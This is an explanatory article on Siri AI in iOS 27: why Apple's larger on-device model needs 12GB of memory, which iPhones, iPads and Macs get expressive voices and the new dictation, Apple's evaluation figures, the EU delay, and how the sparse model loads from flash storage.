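# Siri AI in iOS 27: the 12GB memory requirement and paid usage tiers

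## What Siri AI is and where its requests are processed

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple released it in September 2026 with iOS 27 and the matching systems for the iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. It is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Siri AI does some of its work on the user's device and some on servers in data centers. The most powerful on-device model needs at least 12GB of memory, so it can't run on the standard iPhone 17. Features that run on servers have usage limits, and Apple plans to raise them for people who pay for larger plans of iCloud+, its storage subscription.

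### What Siri AI does

Apple first promised a more personal Siri in 2024 but struggled to deliver it, according to *Apple Introduces Redesigned Siri AI* (Waters, 2026). In the meantime, Siri handled a fixed range of commands, such as setting a timer or calling a contact. In *Apple’s New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal*, Avi Greengart, an analyst at the advisory firm Techsponential, called it "relatively programmatic and limited" compared with assistants built on large language models.

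Like those assistants, Siri AI takes open-ended questions and follow-ups. It can also draw on what is on the user's device. In examples from Apple's announcement (Apple, 2026), a user can ask for the restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or for the confirmation number in an old hotel email. Apple calls this personal context understanding. With onscreen awareness, Siri AI can also answer questions about what is on the screen. In another of Apple's examples, someone who gets a text about a potluck can ask Siri what to bring and then have it add a recipe to the Notes app. For questions about the wider world, such as when and where to see the next solar eclipse, Siri AI looks up current information on the web.

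Siri AI can also act inside apps, for instance by editing a set of photos and sharing them. When it drafts a message or an email, it can match how the user normally writes to that recipient, such as using short bullet points for a manager. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone.

Much of this depends on support from other companies' apps. According to Apple's developer documentation, developers can add their app's content to the index behind Spotlight, Apple's built-in search function, and describe the actions the app offers. They do not have to define the phrases that trigger an action. Siri largely cannot search personal content in apps whose developers do not add this support.

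Siri AI is a large improvement over the old Siri but is less impressive compared with what Apple's rivals offer. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) noted that those rivals had by then moved on to agents that write code and carry out tasks at work.

### Memory, storage and the size of a model

Memory is the fast working space that a device's processors share. It holds whatever the device is currently using. On a phone with 12GB of memory, the operating system, open apps and any running AI model must all fit in that 12GB.

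Flash storage is larger and slower than memory, and it keeps its contents when the power is off. When someone opens a photo, the phone copies it from flash storage into memory. AI models also take up flash storage. According to Apple's support page, Apple Intelligence needs up to 14GB of storage on devices that get the largest on-device model and up to 8GB on other iPhones, iPads and Macs.

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. In a formula that estimates a flat's rent from its floor area and distance from the city center, the two parameters are the amounts added per square meter and subtracted per kilometer. Language models have billions of parameters. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every request, while a "sparse" model uses only some, called its active parameters.

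Quantization rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Four bits can encode 16 different values. If those values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a parameter of 0.417 is rounded to 0.467. The model loses a little accuracy but takes up much less space. For example, 3 billion parameters take up 6GB at 16 bits each, but 1.5GB at four bits. Apple uses a method that prepares a model for this rounding during training, so that it loses less accuracy. In its June overview of the models, Apple wrote that it had compressed them "substantially", but did not give the number of bits.

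### The five models

Apple Intelligence uses five models, the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Two run on the device, and the other three run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests on servers without storing the user's data or showing it to Apple.

| Model | Published size | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | On the device | General text and image understanding |
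| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | On devices with at least 12GB of memory | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's own chips | General server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Not published | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's own chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not published | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning, tasks that need several tools |

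Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and trained them on TPUs, Google's AI chips. For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple worked with Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's cloud, with what Apple says are the same privacy guarantees.

Apple has confirmed that Google helped build Siri AI's models and that one of them runs on hardware in Google's cloud. Apple's overview does not mention Gemini, Google's own family of models, or explain which company did what. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, called Siri AI "powered by Google" in June, as Chan reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), but this was an aside in an argument about competition and is weak evidence about how the models work.

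### One request on the device, one on a server

Suppose that someone with an iPhone 17 Pro dictates a text message in English.

1. The user speaks, and AFM 3 Core Advanced turns the speech into text on the phone. Apple has documented this, both in its overview and on its Apple Intelligence product page for Ireland, which attributes the better dictation to a new on-device model.
2. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts it needs into memory. Apple has documented this too.
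3. About 1 billion of the model's 20 billion parameters are active. Apple reported its dictation tests at that size. It is a fair inference that the released feature uses the same setting.
4. The text appears with capitals, punctuation and formatting in place, as Apple documented in its announcement.

Apple's overview does not cover whether the model stays in memory between dictations, or what the phone does when a demanding app needs that memory.

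The same person might also ask Siri to draft an email to a manager in the style they normally use with each other.

1. Siri AI calls on what Apple terms the system orchestrator, which gives it access to the Spotlight index and to the "App Toolbox", apparently the set of actions that apps offer. Apple has documented that both work entirely on the device. It has not described how they figure in this particular request.
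2. The request goes to a server. This is an inference, though a good one. Apple's Irish page attaches the notice "Usage limits may apply" to writing with Siri, and Apple ties those limits to features that rely on server models. Some short drafts may never leave the phone.
3. A server model writes the draft. AFM 3 Cloud is the likeliest candidate, because Apple calls it the "workhorse" of the server models, but Apple does not name the model that does this job. Nor does it specify how much of the user's earlier correspondence goes along with the request.
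4. The draft comes back, and Private Cloud Compute keeps no copy of the personal data. Apple has documented this promise and says that outside experts can verify it.
5. The request counts toward a daily limit. A user who reaches the limit for a feature has to wait for a time-out to pass before using it again, as Apple explains on its page about usage limits.

For many everyday questions, it is harder to tell whether the device or a server does the processing than it is for these two. When a user asks for the hotel confirmation number, the device searches the index, but Apple has not said which model turns the result into an answer. Neither the announcement nor the overview explains how Siri AI chooses between device and server, so users cannot tell in advance which questions will count toward a limit.

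The division still explains why Apple has two restrictions. A model on the device shares memory with everything else that is running, so the amount of memory determines which model the device can use. If a phone has enough memory to run dictation on the device, that dictation should not count toward the usage limits, since Apple ties them to server models. A server request needs little memory on the phone, but it uses data center capacity that other users also need. At Apple's September event, Lilian Rincon, the company's vice president of AI product marketing, said the limits were due to the reliance on powerful server models, 9to5Mac reported. Rincon added that most iCloud+ plans would include increased access.

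### Release, languages and regions

The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- **June 8:** Apple announces Siri AI at its developers conference and opens it to developers for testing.
- **July 30:** Chief executive Tim Cook mentions "some kind of upgrade possibilities" through iCloud+ on an earnings call, as reported in MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026).
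- **September 14:** Apple releases Siri AI to the public in English, still with a beta label.
- **October 26:** Apple adds more languages.
- **November 16:** The first reports appear of how much use each iCloud+ plan includes.

Apple had planned to offer Siri AI in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Speakers of German, Italian or Dutch can therefore use many of its other features in their own language, but Siri AI was not due in those languages in October.

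Siri AI is not available in China, where Apple says it is still working through regulatory requirements. The other Apple Intelligence features also do not work there on devices bought in mainland China. On devices bought elsewhere, those features are unavailable only if the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple account registered there.

In the European Union, Siri AI works on the Mac and the Vision Pro, but not on the iPhone, the iPad or the Apple Watch. On the day of the announcement, Apple promised Siri AI to Watch users in the EU in its main press release, but ruled it out in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) because the Watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. The Irish product page also lists the Watch among the exclusions. Other new Apple Intelligence features, including the photo-editing tools and the image generator Image Playground, do work on iPhones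 and iPads in the EU.

The cause is a dispute over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple argues that the Commission's reading of the law would force it to let any virtual assistant reach users' private data and control their apps without essential protections. Apple proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while it phased in this system over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

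According to Chan, Regnier said that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. An EU official later told reporters that the delay could have entrenched Apple's service for at least two years before others had a chance to compete (MacRumors, 2026). Both sides describe much the same proposal, in which Apple would launch first and open up to rivals in stages, but they disagree about whether security justifies the head start.

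In early October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman still thought a further delay of about five months was the best case, according to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*. By November 2, Apple had softened its tone and was calling its work with the EU constructive, as mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) noted. mobiFlip expects Siri AI to reach European iPhones in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5. That is a guess, though it fits Gurman's estimate, and Apple has not given a date.

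## Which devices and features the 12GB requirement affects

Apple set out the 12GB requirement in a footnote to its announcement of June 8. The footnote covers AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of the two on-device models, and the features it enables, "like expressive voices and more advanced dictation". Apple gave a separate condition for each kind of device:

- An iPhone has to be an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or an iPhone 17 Pro Max.
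- An iPad needs an M4 chip or later and at least 12GB of memory.
- A Mac needs an M3 chip or later and at least 12GB of memory.
- A Vision Pro needs the M5 chip. It gets the model and the expressive voices.

M chips are the processors Apple designs for most Macs and its more powerful iPads. A higher number means a newer generation.

Apple named the supported iPhones but gave no memory figure for them, so the 12GB figure comes from press reports. *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that the standard iPhone 17 has 8GB. *The iPhone 17 Can't Do This With Siri. The iPhone 18 Will* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that the three iPhones in the footnote were the only ones with 12GB at the time. Apple does state a 12GB requirement for iPads and Macs, so there is little reason to doubt that it also applies to iPhones.

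### Three groups of devices

The table shows what each device could run in November 2026. The first row combines the list of supported devices in My Mobile India's *Apple Devices Eligible for iOS 27, iPadOS 27, macOS 27* with Apple's list of devices with Apple Intelligence. The other two rows are based on Apple's list.

| What the device runs | iPhone | iPad | Mac | Vision Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
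| The new operating system, without Apple Intelligence | iPhone 11 to iPhone 15 and 15 Plus; iPhone SE (2020 and 2022) | Older models, such as the iPad Pro and iPad Air of 2020 and the iPad mini of 2021 | None | None |
| Siri AI, with AFM 3 Core as the only on-device model (8GB, or more with an older chip) | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; all iPhone 16 models; iPhone 17 and 17e | M1 to M3; M4 or later with 8GB; iPad mini with A17 Pro and apparently A20 Pro | M1 and M2; M3 or later with 8GB; MacBook Neo | Earlier version |
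| Siri AI, with AFM 3 Core Advanced as well | iPhone Air; iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max; iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max; iPhone Duo | M4 or later with at least 12GB | M3 or later with at least 12GB | M5 version |

The table has no column for the Apple Watch because the watch relies on a paired iPhone. Language and region limits also apply.

### What the standard iPhone 17 gets and what it lacks

The standard iPhone 17 runs Siri AI, including personal context, onscreen awareness and the Siri app. It also has Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or the screen shows. MacRumors' *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (2026) explained that all of these work on every iPhone that has Apple Intelligence, back to the iPhone 15 Pro.

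The iPhone 17 lacks the expressive voices, which have sliders for how lively Siri sounds and how fast it talks, and the more accurate dictation. Siri still speaks and the phone still takes dictation, but both use the older technology.

The iPhone 17 gets Siri AI, but not the features that depend on the larger model. Most of what Apple showed in June, including personal context and actions inside apps, does not depend on that model. *iPhone 17 won't get iOS 27's top-tier features, here's why* (Christoffel, 2026) and TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* (2026) are both about particular features. Neither headline is false, but someone who read only the headlines could think the phone lacks Siri AI altogether. TechSpot overstates the restriction when it calls the missing features the "most sought-after" of the on-device ones, although some people did want better dictation more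 than anything else.

TechRadar pointed out that Apple's footnote uses the word "like" to introduce the voices and the dictation as examples, so Apple could reserve more features for AFM 3 Core Advanced without changing the wording.

### Why 12GB is not always enough

An iPad or Mac must meet both a chip requirement and a memory requirement, and many meet only one.

An M4 iPad with 8GB of memory has a new enough chip but too little memory, so it runs Siri AI with the smaller model, as an iPhone 17 does. The same is true of an M3 Mac with 8GB. Owners of M4 iPads and M3 Macs can't tell from the chip's name alone which model their device runs, so they have to check how much memory it has. On a Mac, the "About This Mac" window shows this.

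An M2 Mac with 16GB or 24GB of memory exceeds the 12GB requirement but does not get AFM 3 Core Advanced, because Apple requires an M3. An M1 iPad with 16GB does not get it either. One commenter under the MacRumors article on the iPhone 17 asked what was wrong with that iPad if memory was the issue. Memory can't be the only reason for the restriction, since 12GB is necessary but not sufficient.

The chip requirement also differs. A Mac needs at least an M3 and an iPad at least an M4, so no M3 iPad qualifies.

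The MacBook Neo, a lower-priced Mac, runs Siri AI but doesn't meet Apple's requirement for the larger model. On a Mac, that model requires an M3 or later, and the Neo has an A18 Pro, a chip from Apple's iPhone line.

Apple's footnote covers the M5 Vision Pro in a separate sentence, which lists "the model and expressive voices" but not dictation. Tom's Guide nevertheless included the headset among devices that support all the features, and MacRumors (2026) listed it among those that get the upgraded dictation. Apple's own wording is better evidence. The M5 Vision Pro also appears in Apple's later requirements for customizing Siri's voice, quoted by 9to5Mac, which is consistent with the footnote. Since the headset runs the model, it presumably has enough memory and processing power for dictation too, but Apple doesn't explain the omission in the footnote.

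### The 8GB minimum since 2024

Before June 2026, whether a device supported Apple Intelligence was a yes-or-no question. The minimum had been 8GB of memory since Apple introduced the system in 2024, and MacRumors noted that Apple had never before raised it for any feature. All supported devices used the same on-device model, from an iPhone 16 to a Mac with 64GB.

Christoffel saw the requirement as a repeat of June 2024, when Apple announced that Apple Intelligence would run on only two iPhones, the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max. This excluded the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which were also current models. In both years, the standard iPhone released the previous autumn did not meet the requirements. The iPhone 17 is less affected, though, because it lacks two features, while the iPhone 15 still has no Apple Intelligence.

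In 2026, for the first time, some devices that support Apple Intelligence do not support its most advanced on-device model. TechRepublic noted this split in August and complained that Apple had not clearly labeled the new tier. The complaint is fair, because the main text of Apple's June announcement mentioned only "products that support Apple's most advanced on-device model ever" and left the names of those products to a footnote.

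### How buyers reacted

At the June keynote, nine months after the iPhone 17 came out, Apple's senior vice president of software engineering, Craig Federighi, said the model and its features would come to "our most capable iPhone, iPad, and Mac systems", Tom's Guide reported.

Some iPhone 17 owners were annoyed. One commented under the MacRumors article on the phone that such a new model "should not be left out of anything" and that Apple should make the features work with 8GB or not offer them. Another doubted that two such improvements could need an extra 4GB. Each comment had a score of about 20 votes.

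In the most popular comment, with a score of 43, a user complained that the older iPhone 16 Pro also doesn't get the larger model, although Apple had marketed it as "built for Apple Intelligence". A member made the same complaint in the forum thread for MacRumors' *Siri AI Gains Customizable Voice Expressiveness and Pace* and called the slogan a lie. Another replied that the phone worked with the Apple Intelligence of its day. TechRadar took a similar view because the iPhone 16 Pro and the iPhone 17 can run everything Apple announced as Apple Intelligence in 2024.

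That defense works against the charge that Apple broke a promise, but it is less convincing as a reply to someone who bought an iPhone 17 in spring 2026 and reasonably expected it to support every feature of that year's software.

Dictation bothered people in the thread more than the voices did. One called it the only feature they had been looking forward to. An iPhone 16 Pro owner who had planned to wait another year or two was now considering an iPhone 18 Pro. The commenters are a few dozen enthusiasts on a fan site, so their views don't show how typical iPhone 17 owners feel. Many of those owners may never notice the difference.

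In *Apple Is Craftily Using Siri AI*, Saleem accused Apple of using the restriction to steer buyers toward the more expensive iPhones, arguing that Apple could have offered both features on cheaper phones by running them on servers but chose not to. Apple does gain if people upgrade, as the iPhone 16 Pro owner was considering. But Saleem's argument does not establish a motive, because a company that only wanted to keep dictation off its servers, for cost or privacy reasons, would have made the same choice.

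Apple does not appear to have publicly answered these complaints. The closest thing to an explanation in the coverage is Federighi's earlier remark about the "most capable" systems, which he made before the complaints.

### What has changed since the release

Apple has added new iPhones to the list and kept the conditions for everything else. In early November, its support page listed a group of devices that need 14GB of storage. The group contains every device in the June footnote, with the same chip and memory conditions for iPads and Macs. It also contains the iPhone Duo and "iPhone 17 Pro models and later", which includes the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max that Apple announced on September 9. The page does not name AFM 3 Core Advanced, but the group matches the footnote closely enough that the 14GB requirement is a good guide to which devices get it.

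The iPhone Duo, the first foldable iPhone (Apple, 2026), therefore qualifies. New Macs generally do too. The iMac that Apple announced on October 27 and the new 14-inch MacBook Pro both have an M6 chip, so any version with at least 12GB of memory qualifies. The same should be true of the Mac mini and Mac Studio that went on sale on September 22.

The new iPad mini is harder to classify. Apple (2026) released it on November 6 with an A20 Pro chip and promised Siri AI on it. The support page lists it among the devices with Apple Intelligence, but the 14GB group covers only iPads with "M4 and later", and the A20 Pro is not an M chip. Read literally, that wording excludes the iPad mini. Apple is very unlikely to have overlooked the device, since it appears higher up on the same page.

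According to Apple's *iPad mini Technical Specifications*, the 512GB version has a better chip than the others, with six processor cores instead of five and two Neural Engines instead of one. The Neural Engine is the part of the chip that Apple designed for AI. Apple could enable the larger AI model on that version alone, but until it says so, a buyer who wants the new dictation is safer assuming that no iPad mini has it.

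Siri AI also came to two home devices in October, a new HomePod mini speaker and a new Apple TV 4K. Neither is on Apple's list of devices for the larger model.

Both features started as optional previews in the first test version of iOS 27, so even people with a qualifying phone had to turn them on. By late November, Apple's product page was advertising both as regular features. The improved dictation worked only in English, regardless of device.

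Only two features still seem to require 12GB of memory. The first major update, iOS 27.2, came out on October 26 and lets Siri AI recall details from earlier conversations, such as a restaurant it recommended. MacRumors' summary of the update doesn't link this ability to the larger model.

### The standard iPhone 18

Apple did not release a standard iPhone 18 in the autumn of 2026. The phone is due in 2027, and reports disagree about whether it will have the required 12GB of memory.

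In mid-June, MacRumors cited a report in the trade publication DigiTimes that KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, had predicted 12GB of memory. The headline confidently stating that the iPhone 18 will do what the iPhone 17 can't was based on that prediction.

Ten days later, Ming-Chi Kuo, a well-known Apple analyst, instead predicted 9GB for the iPhone 18 and the cheaper iPhone 18e, 1GB more than their predecessors have (iClarified, *Apple to Upgrade Base iPhone 18 Memory to 9GB*, 2026). Kuo thought the extra gigabyte was meant to keep the existing Apple Intelligence features running smoothly on the cheaper phones, and he expected the Pro and foldable models to have 12GB (Schwarzenbach, *Trotz wachsendem RAM im iPhone 18*, 2026). With 9GB, the iPhone 18 would miss the same two features as the iPhone 17 (Mangalam, *The regular iPhone 18 may miss out on two major Siri*, 2026). Saleem expected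 the phone to stay at 8GB, which would have the same result.

Kuo's forecast is the more detailed of the two and includes a reason for the unusual number. It could still be wrong, since he made it long before the phone is due, and Apple could also change the requirement before then. Buyers who want the better dictation can't count on the standard iPhone 18 having it.

For now, some iPhones sold new don't run the larger model. In late November, Apple's product page still showed three of these in the current range: the iPhone 16, 17 and 17e.

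### Which model other companies' apps can use

Apple lets developers build its on-device model into their own apps, so the split affects more than Siri. In the Apple developer forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a developer asked whether the model would vary between devices such as a standard iPhone and a Pro. An Apple employee replied that it would. Until then, every device had used the same on-device model, apart from updates over time. From the autumn, the most powerful devices would be able to run AFM 3 Core Advanced, while all others would run only AFM 3 Core.

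The employee advised, "Plan to have different models." A developer whose app summarizes lecture notes, for example, would have to test it on both kinds of device. A prompt that works well with the 20-billion-parameter model may give poor results with the 3-billion-parameter one, and a developer who owns only an iPhone 17 Pro might not find out until customers complain.

The claim that iPhone 17 owners miss just two features is right about the features Apple has announced, but in other companies' apps, the same feature could give better answers on an iPhone 17 Pro than on an iPhone 17. How often that happens will depend on how many developers use Apple's models and how they handle the difference. The employee wrote during the test period and warned that the details and guidance could change before the release.

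## What the two restricted features do and how much better they are

The two features that need the larger model are expressive voices and the new dictation. Apple has tested each against the system it replaces.

### Expressive voices

The sliders for Siri's pace and expressivity each have five levels. 9to5Mac reported that when a user moves one, Siri plays a continuous sample that changes with the setting.

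The sliders did not work until the third test version, and at first they covered only two new American voices, one male and one female. By August they worked with seven American and four British voices, but not yet with other accents, according to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026).

In July, the reviewer in Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* welcomed the controls, finding most voice assistants "either too chipper or too slow".

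### The new dictation

The new dictation adds capitals, punctuation and formatting, and is also meant to handle disfluencies, which are the hesitations, repeated words and false starts of ordinary speech.

The example below is an illustration, not output from a real device. The older version makes the kinds of mistakes that Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 beta has new and improved dictation software* describes in iOS 26, which turned filler words into real words such as "where" and mixed up words that sound alike.

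- Spoken: "Um, can you ask Priya whether the, the invoice is right? I'll write to the bank on Monday."
- Older dictation: "Where can you ask Priya weather the the invoice is right. I'll right to the bank on Monday."
- New dictation: "Can you ask Priya whether the invoice is right? I'll write to the bank on Monday."

The new dictation works in any app that uses Apple's keyboard and helps Siri AI understand spoken requests. Because it runs entirely on the device, the quality is the same with or without a network connection, 9to5Mac noted.

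### Apple's test of the voices

Apple evaluated the voices by mean opinion score, a common measure of speech quality. Listeners rate samples on a five-point scale, and the score is the average rating. If 28 of every 100 ratings went up by one point and the others stayed the same, the score would rise by 0.28.

In June, Apple reported that the new voices scored 4.15 overall, compared with 3.87 for its existing voices. On conversational text, such as a group chat read aloud, the new voices scored 4.24 and the old ones 3.82.

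A team at Apple described the ratings in more detail in *Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026), a research paper on the speech system. The ratings were crowd-sourced and covered five voices and three kinds of speech: Siri's usual answers, conversation and navigation directions. The team also counted the samples that had no tremors, slurs or glitches, and every navigation sample qualified.

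The paper does not give separate scores for Siri's usual answers and for directions. If the three kinds of speech counted equally toward the overall score, these two improved by about 0.21 on average, half as much as conversation. The voices therefore probably improved least at the tasks Siri has done for years.

Apple considers an increase of 0.1 "highly noticeable". By that standard, the new voices are clearly better, but Apple cites no evidence for the standard in either document. People may also notice a difference more easily when they hear two voices one after the other than when they use one phone every day.

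A perfect 5 is also an unrealistic target. In a separate test in the paper, software that predicts listeners' ratings gave the original recordings only 4.07. That test used different material, so its score isn't directly comparable with Apple's 4.15, but it suggests there may not be much room left for improvement on this scale.

### Apple's test of dictation

For dictation, Apple had graders compare the new system with the old one side by side. On overall quality, they preferred the new system in 44.7 percent of comparisons and the old one in 17.6 percent, and presumably had no preference in the remaining 37.7 percent.

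Apple says graders preferred the new system on all seven dimensions: overall quality, punctuation, capitalization, layout, meaning capture, disfluency handling and style.

When graders had a preference, they chose the new dictation about 72 percent of the time. But in more than half of all comparisons, they preferred the old system or had no preference, so someone who moved from an iPhone 17 to an iPhone 17 Pro would often see no improvement in a given message.

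Apple also did not publish a word error rate, the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken, which speech researchers usually report. A grader could prefer one version because the other misheard a name or because of a comma, so the results do not show how many words each system got wrong.

Both features use the larger model at its lowest setting, with about 1 billion parameters active in Apple's voice and dictation tests. AFM 3 Core, the model on 8GB phones, always uses 3 billion. AFM 3 Core may still be unable to do the same work, because the larger model can draw on a much bigger pool of parameters and Apple built it to handle audio.

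### What the tests leave out

Apple did not publish the number of graders or ratings in either test, so outsiders can't check whether differences of this size exceed the margin of error. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, 100 independent ratings for each system would give a margin of error of about 0.28 on the difference, as large as the improvement. With 10,000 ratings each, it would be about 0.03. A company of Apple's size can easily collect that many, so the improvement is probably real.

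Apple also chose the material and compared the new features only with its own older systems, not with, for example, Google's dictation or specialist dictation apps. Hwang and colleagues did include an outside system, the 2024 speech model Moshi, but only to compare how well the last stage of each system reconstructs recorded sound. The software that predicts ratings gave the two nearly equal scores, 3.97 for Apple's and 3.92 for Moshi's.

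There are no published results for the finished features either. Apple said in June that its figures reflected the models "at their current stage of development", and the paper, dated November 3, has the same voice scores. Apple promised updated evaluations in a technical report "later this summer" but does not appear to have published the report.

Apple's biggest omission is a comparison of the features with other software that an 8GB phone might run. In *iOS 27 améliore enfin la dictée iPhone* (June 2026), Clubic asked why dictation needs 12GB when Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, runs with a tenth of that memory.

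Small speech models are capable. In a 2025 test described in heise online's *Speech-to-text*, a version of Whisper took 40 seconds to transcribe a seven-and-a-half-minute recording on a MacBook Pro. Apple's own transcription at the time took nine seconds but was less accurate. In *YazSes* (2026), a paper on an offline dictation system, speech recognition models of several sizes all ran faster than real time on a laptop processor. The task was easy, though, because the recordings were of people reading aloud clearly.

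Voice models can also be small. *Kokoro 82M TTS* has only 82 million parameters, and an M1 Mac mini can use it to generate 30 seconds of speech in about two seconds. Apple's *Compact Neural TTS Voices for Accessibility* (Jain, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for low-power devices that responds in about 15 milliseconds.

An 8GB phone could therefore probably run better dictation than it has now. It is less clear whether a small model could match AFM 3 Core Advanced, which also has to lay out the text and remove hesitations without changing the meaning. A small model could perhaps transcribe the speech and leave AFM 3 Core to tidy up the result, but Apple has not published a test of that combination.

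### What the 21MB figure covers

Hwang and colleagues reported that their speech system needs a peak of only about 21MB of memory while it runs. An iPhone 17 has nearly 400 times as much, so the figure seems to make the 12GB requirement absurd. But it covers only the last part of the process:

1. AFM 3 Core Advanced produces a series of audio tokens, codes that each stand for a short stretch of speech.
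2. A much smaller model, the detokenizer, converts each token into several layers of more detailed codes. The first layer is a rough approximation of the sound, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. In the same way, 0.417 could be sent as 0.4, then a correction of 0.02, then one of −0.003.
3. The device turns the detailed codes into sound.

The 21MB is the detokenizer's working memory. It does not include AFM 3 Core Advanced or the 329MB of files that the detokenizer needs on the device. At four bits each, 1 billion active parameters would take up 500MB, more than 20 times the detokenizer's working memory.

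The paper's main achievement is that memory use does not grow with the length of the speech. The detokenizer uses only a fixed number of recent tokens, so reading out a long article takes no more memory than reading out a short answer. Hwang and colleagues compared a research version with a conventional design on a data center chip. Their version used 1.13GB for both 20 and 320 seconds of audio, while the conventional one went from 1.78GB to 33.44GB. The version on Apple's devices is more compressed, which helps explain why it needs so much less memory. It takes about 10 milliseconds to produce 160 milliseconds of sound.

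The figure is therefore weak evidence in the argument over the iPhone 17. The detokenizer would easily fit on that phone, but it needs another model to supply the audio tokens. The paper does not test whether a model small enough for an 8GB phone could supply them well.

### Hands-on tests

In the most detailed hands-on test, from June, the Tom's Guide reviewer dictated an entire article using the first test version of iOS 27 on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26 on an iPhone 17 Pro, and Google's dictation on a Pixel 10 Pro.

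iOS 27 was faster and more accurate than iOS 26, which had written "iOS 27's AI" as "iOS 20 7AI". It also left out filler words. But it still turned "one-handed" into 100, and it would have run two paragraphs together with a single period in the middle. The reviewer thought Apple and Google were about equally good at understanding speech and found both useful only in small doses.

The Tom's Guide test may not have used the new dictation, which was still optional at that stage. *The new dictation feature is off-by-default in iOS 27 beta 1* (Mayo, 2026) describes a switch for it, which the Tom's Guide article does not mention. If the switch was off, that would explain the missing punctuation, but not why iOS 27 did better than iOS 26 in other ways.

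The blogger Matt Birchler wrote in Birchtree's *Advanced Dictation is off by default in iOS 27* that he had noticed no change in dictation until he found the switch for the new version. He then considered it "definitely an improvement", but not as good as the dictation apps Aqua Voice and Wispr Flow on the Mac. In July, an iPhone 17 Pro Max owner wrote in *Replacing Ai dictation keyboards with smarter dictation inios 27*, a thread on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users, that the new dictation was much less accurate than Wispr Flow but less irritating than the old one.

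All these people used test versions, and there is little evidence about the final release. Spokenly, which sells its own dictation app, mentions forum reports that the final release turns the new dictation on automatically. No published test appears to compare an iPhone 17 with an iPhone 17 Pro on the final release of iOS 27. The closest substitute is the Tom's Guide comparison with iOS 26, because the iPhone 17 still has the older dictation.

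### How much the owner of an 8GB phone loses

Most owners of 8GB phones lose little. The Siri AI features that impressed Moren (2026) in *iOS 27 Review* also work on the 8GB iPhone 17. While driving, Moren asked for an old podcast episode by its subject, and Siri found and played it. Siri also found the date of a pool party in a text message and added a flight from a web page to the calendar. *Siri AI Hands On* reports using the assistant to search the phone's contents and draft messages on an iPhone 16 Pro Max, which also has 8GB.

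Being limited to the older voices is a minor loss for someone who mostly reads Siri's answers on the screen, but it matters more to people who listen to Siri for long periods, including many blind users.

Of the two features, dictation is the greater loss, at least in English, the only language the new version supports. Someone who dictates a few short messages a day will have a few more mistakes to correct, but the extra corrections matter more to people who dictate long texts or find typing difficult. Birchler and the AppleVis user both rated Wispr Flow above Apple's new dictation, so an iPhone 17 owner who dictates a lot should try a separate dictation app before paying for a Pro.

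## How a 20-billion-parameter model runs on a phone

AFM 3 Core Advanced has almost seven times as many parameters as AFM 3 Core, the model on 8GB phones. At four bits each, its 20 billion parameters would take up 10GB of an iPhone 17 Pro's 12GB of memory, leaving only 2GB for the operating system and every open app. Large language models normally need all their parameters in memory while they run. Apple instead keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the part that a request needs.

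Apple outlined this design in June but gave few numbers. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) has the best figures, measured by running the released model on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48GB of memory. Apple's license bars users from taking its software apart, so Simon observed the model as it ran, recording which files the Mac read, how much memory the model used and how much power it drew. The figures may differ somewhat on an iPhone.

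### From flash storage to an answer

Language models write one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. For speech, AFM 3 Core Advanced produces audio tokens instead. Most of its parameters belong to experts, which are blocks that the device can load or leave out depending on the request.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The full model starts in flash storage. Simon found a 4.95GB file there that appears to hold all 20 billion parameters, which works out at about two bits for each. Two bits can encode only four different values, so Apple has compressed the model heavily.
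2. A small dense block reads the prompt and picks a fixed set of experts for it.
3. The device copies these "routed" experts into memory, where they join the "shared" experts that the model uses for every request. On Simon's Mac, about 667MB of the model stayed in memory all the time, presumably including the shared experts.
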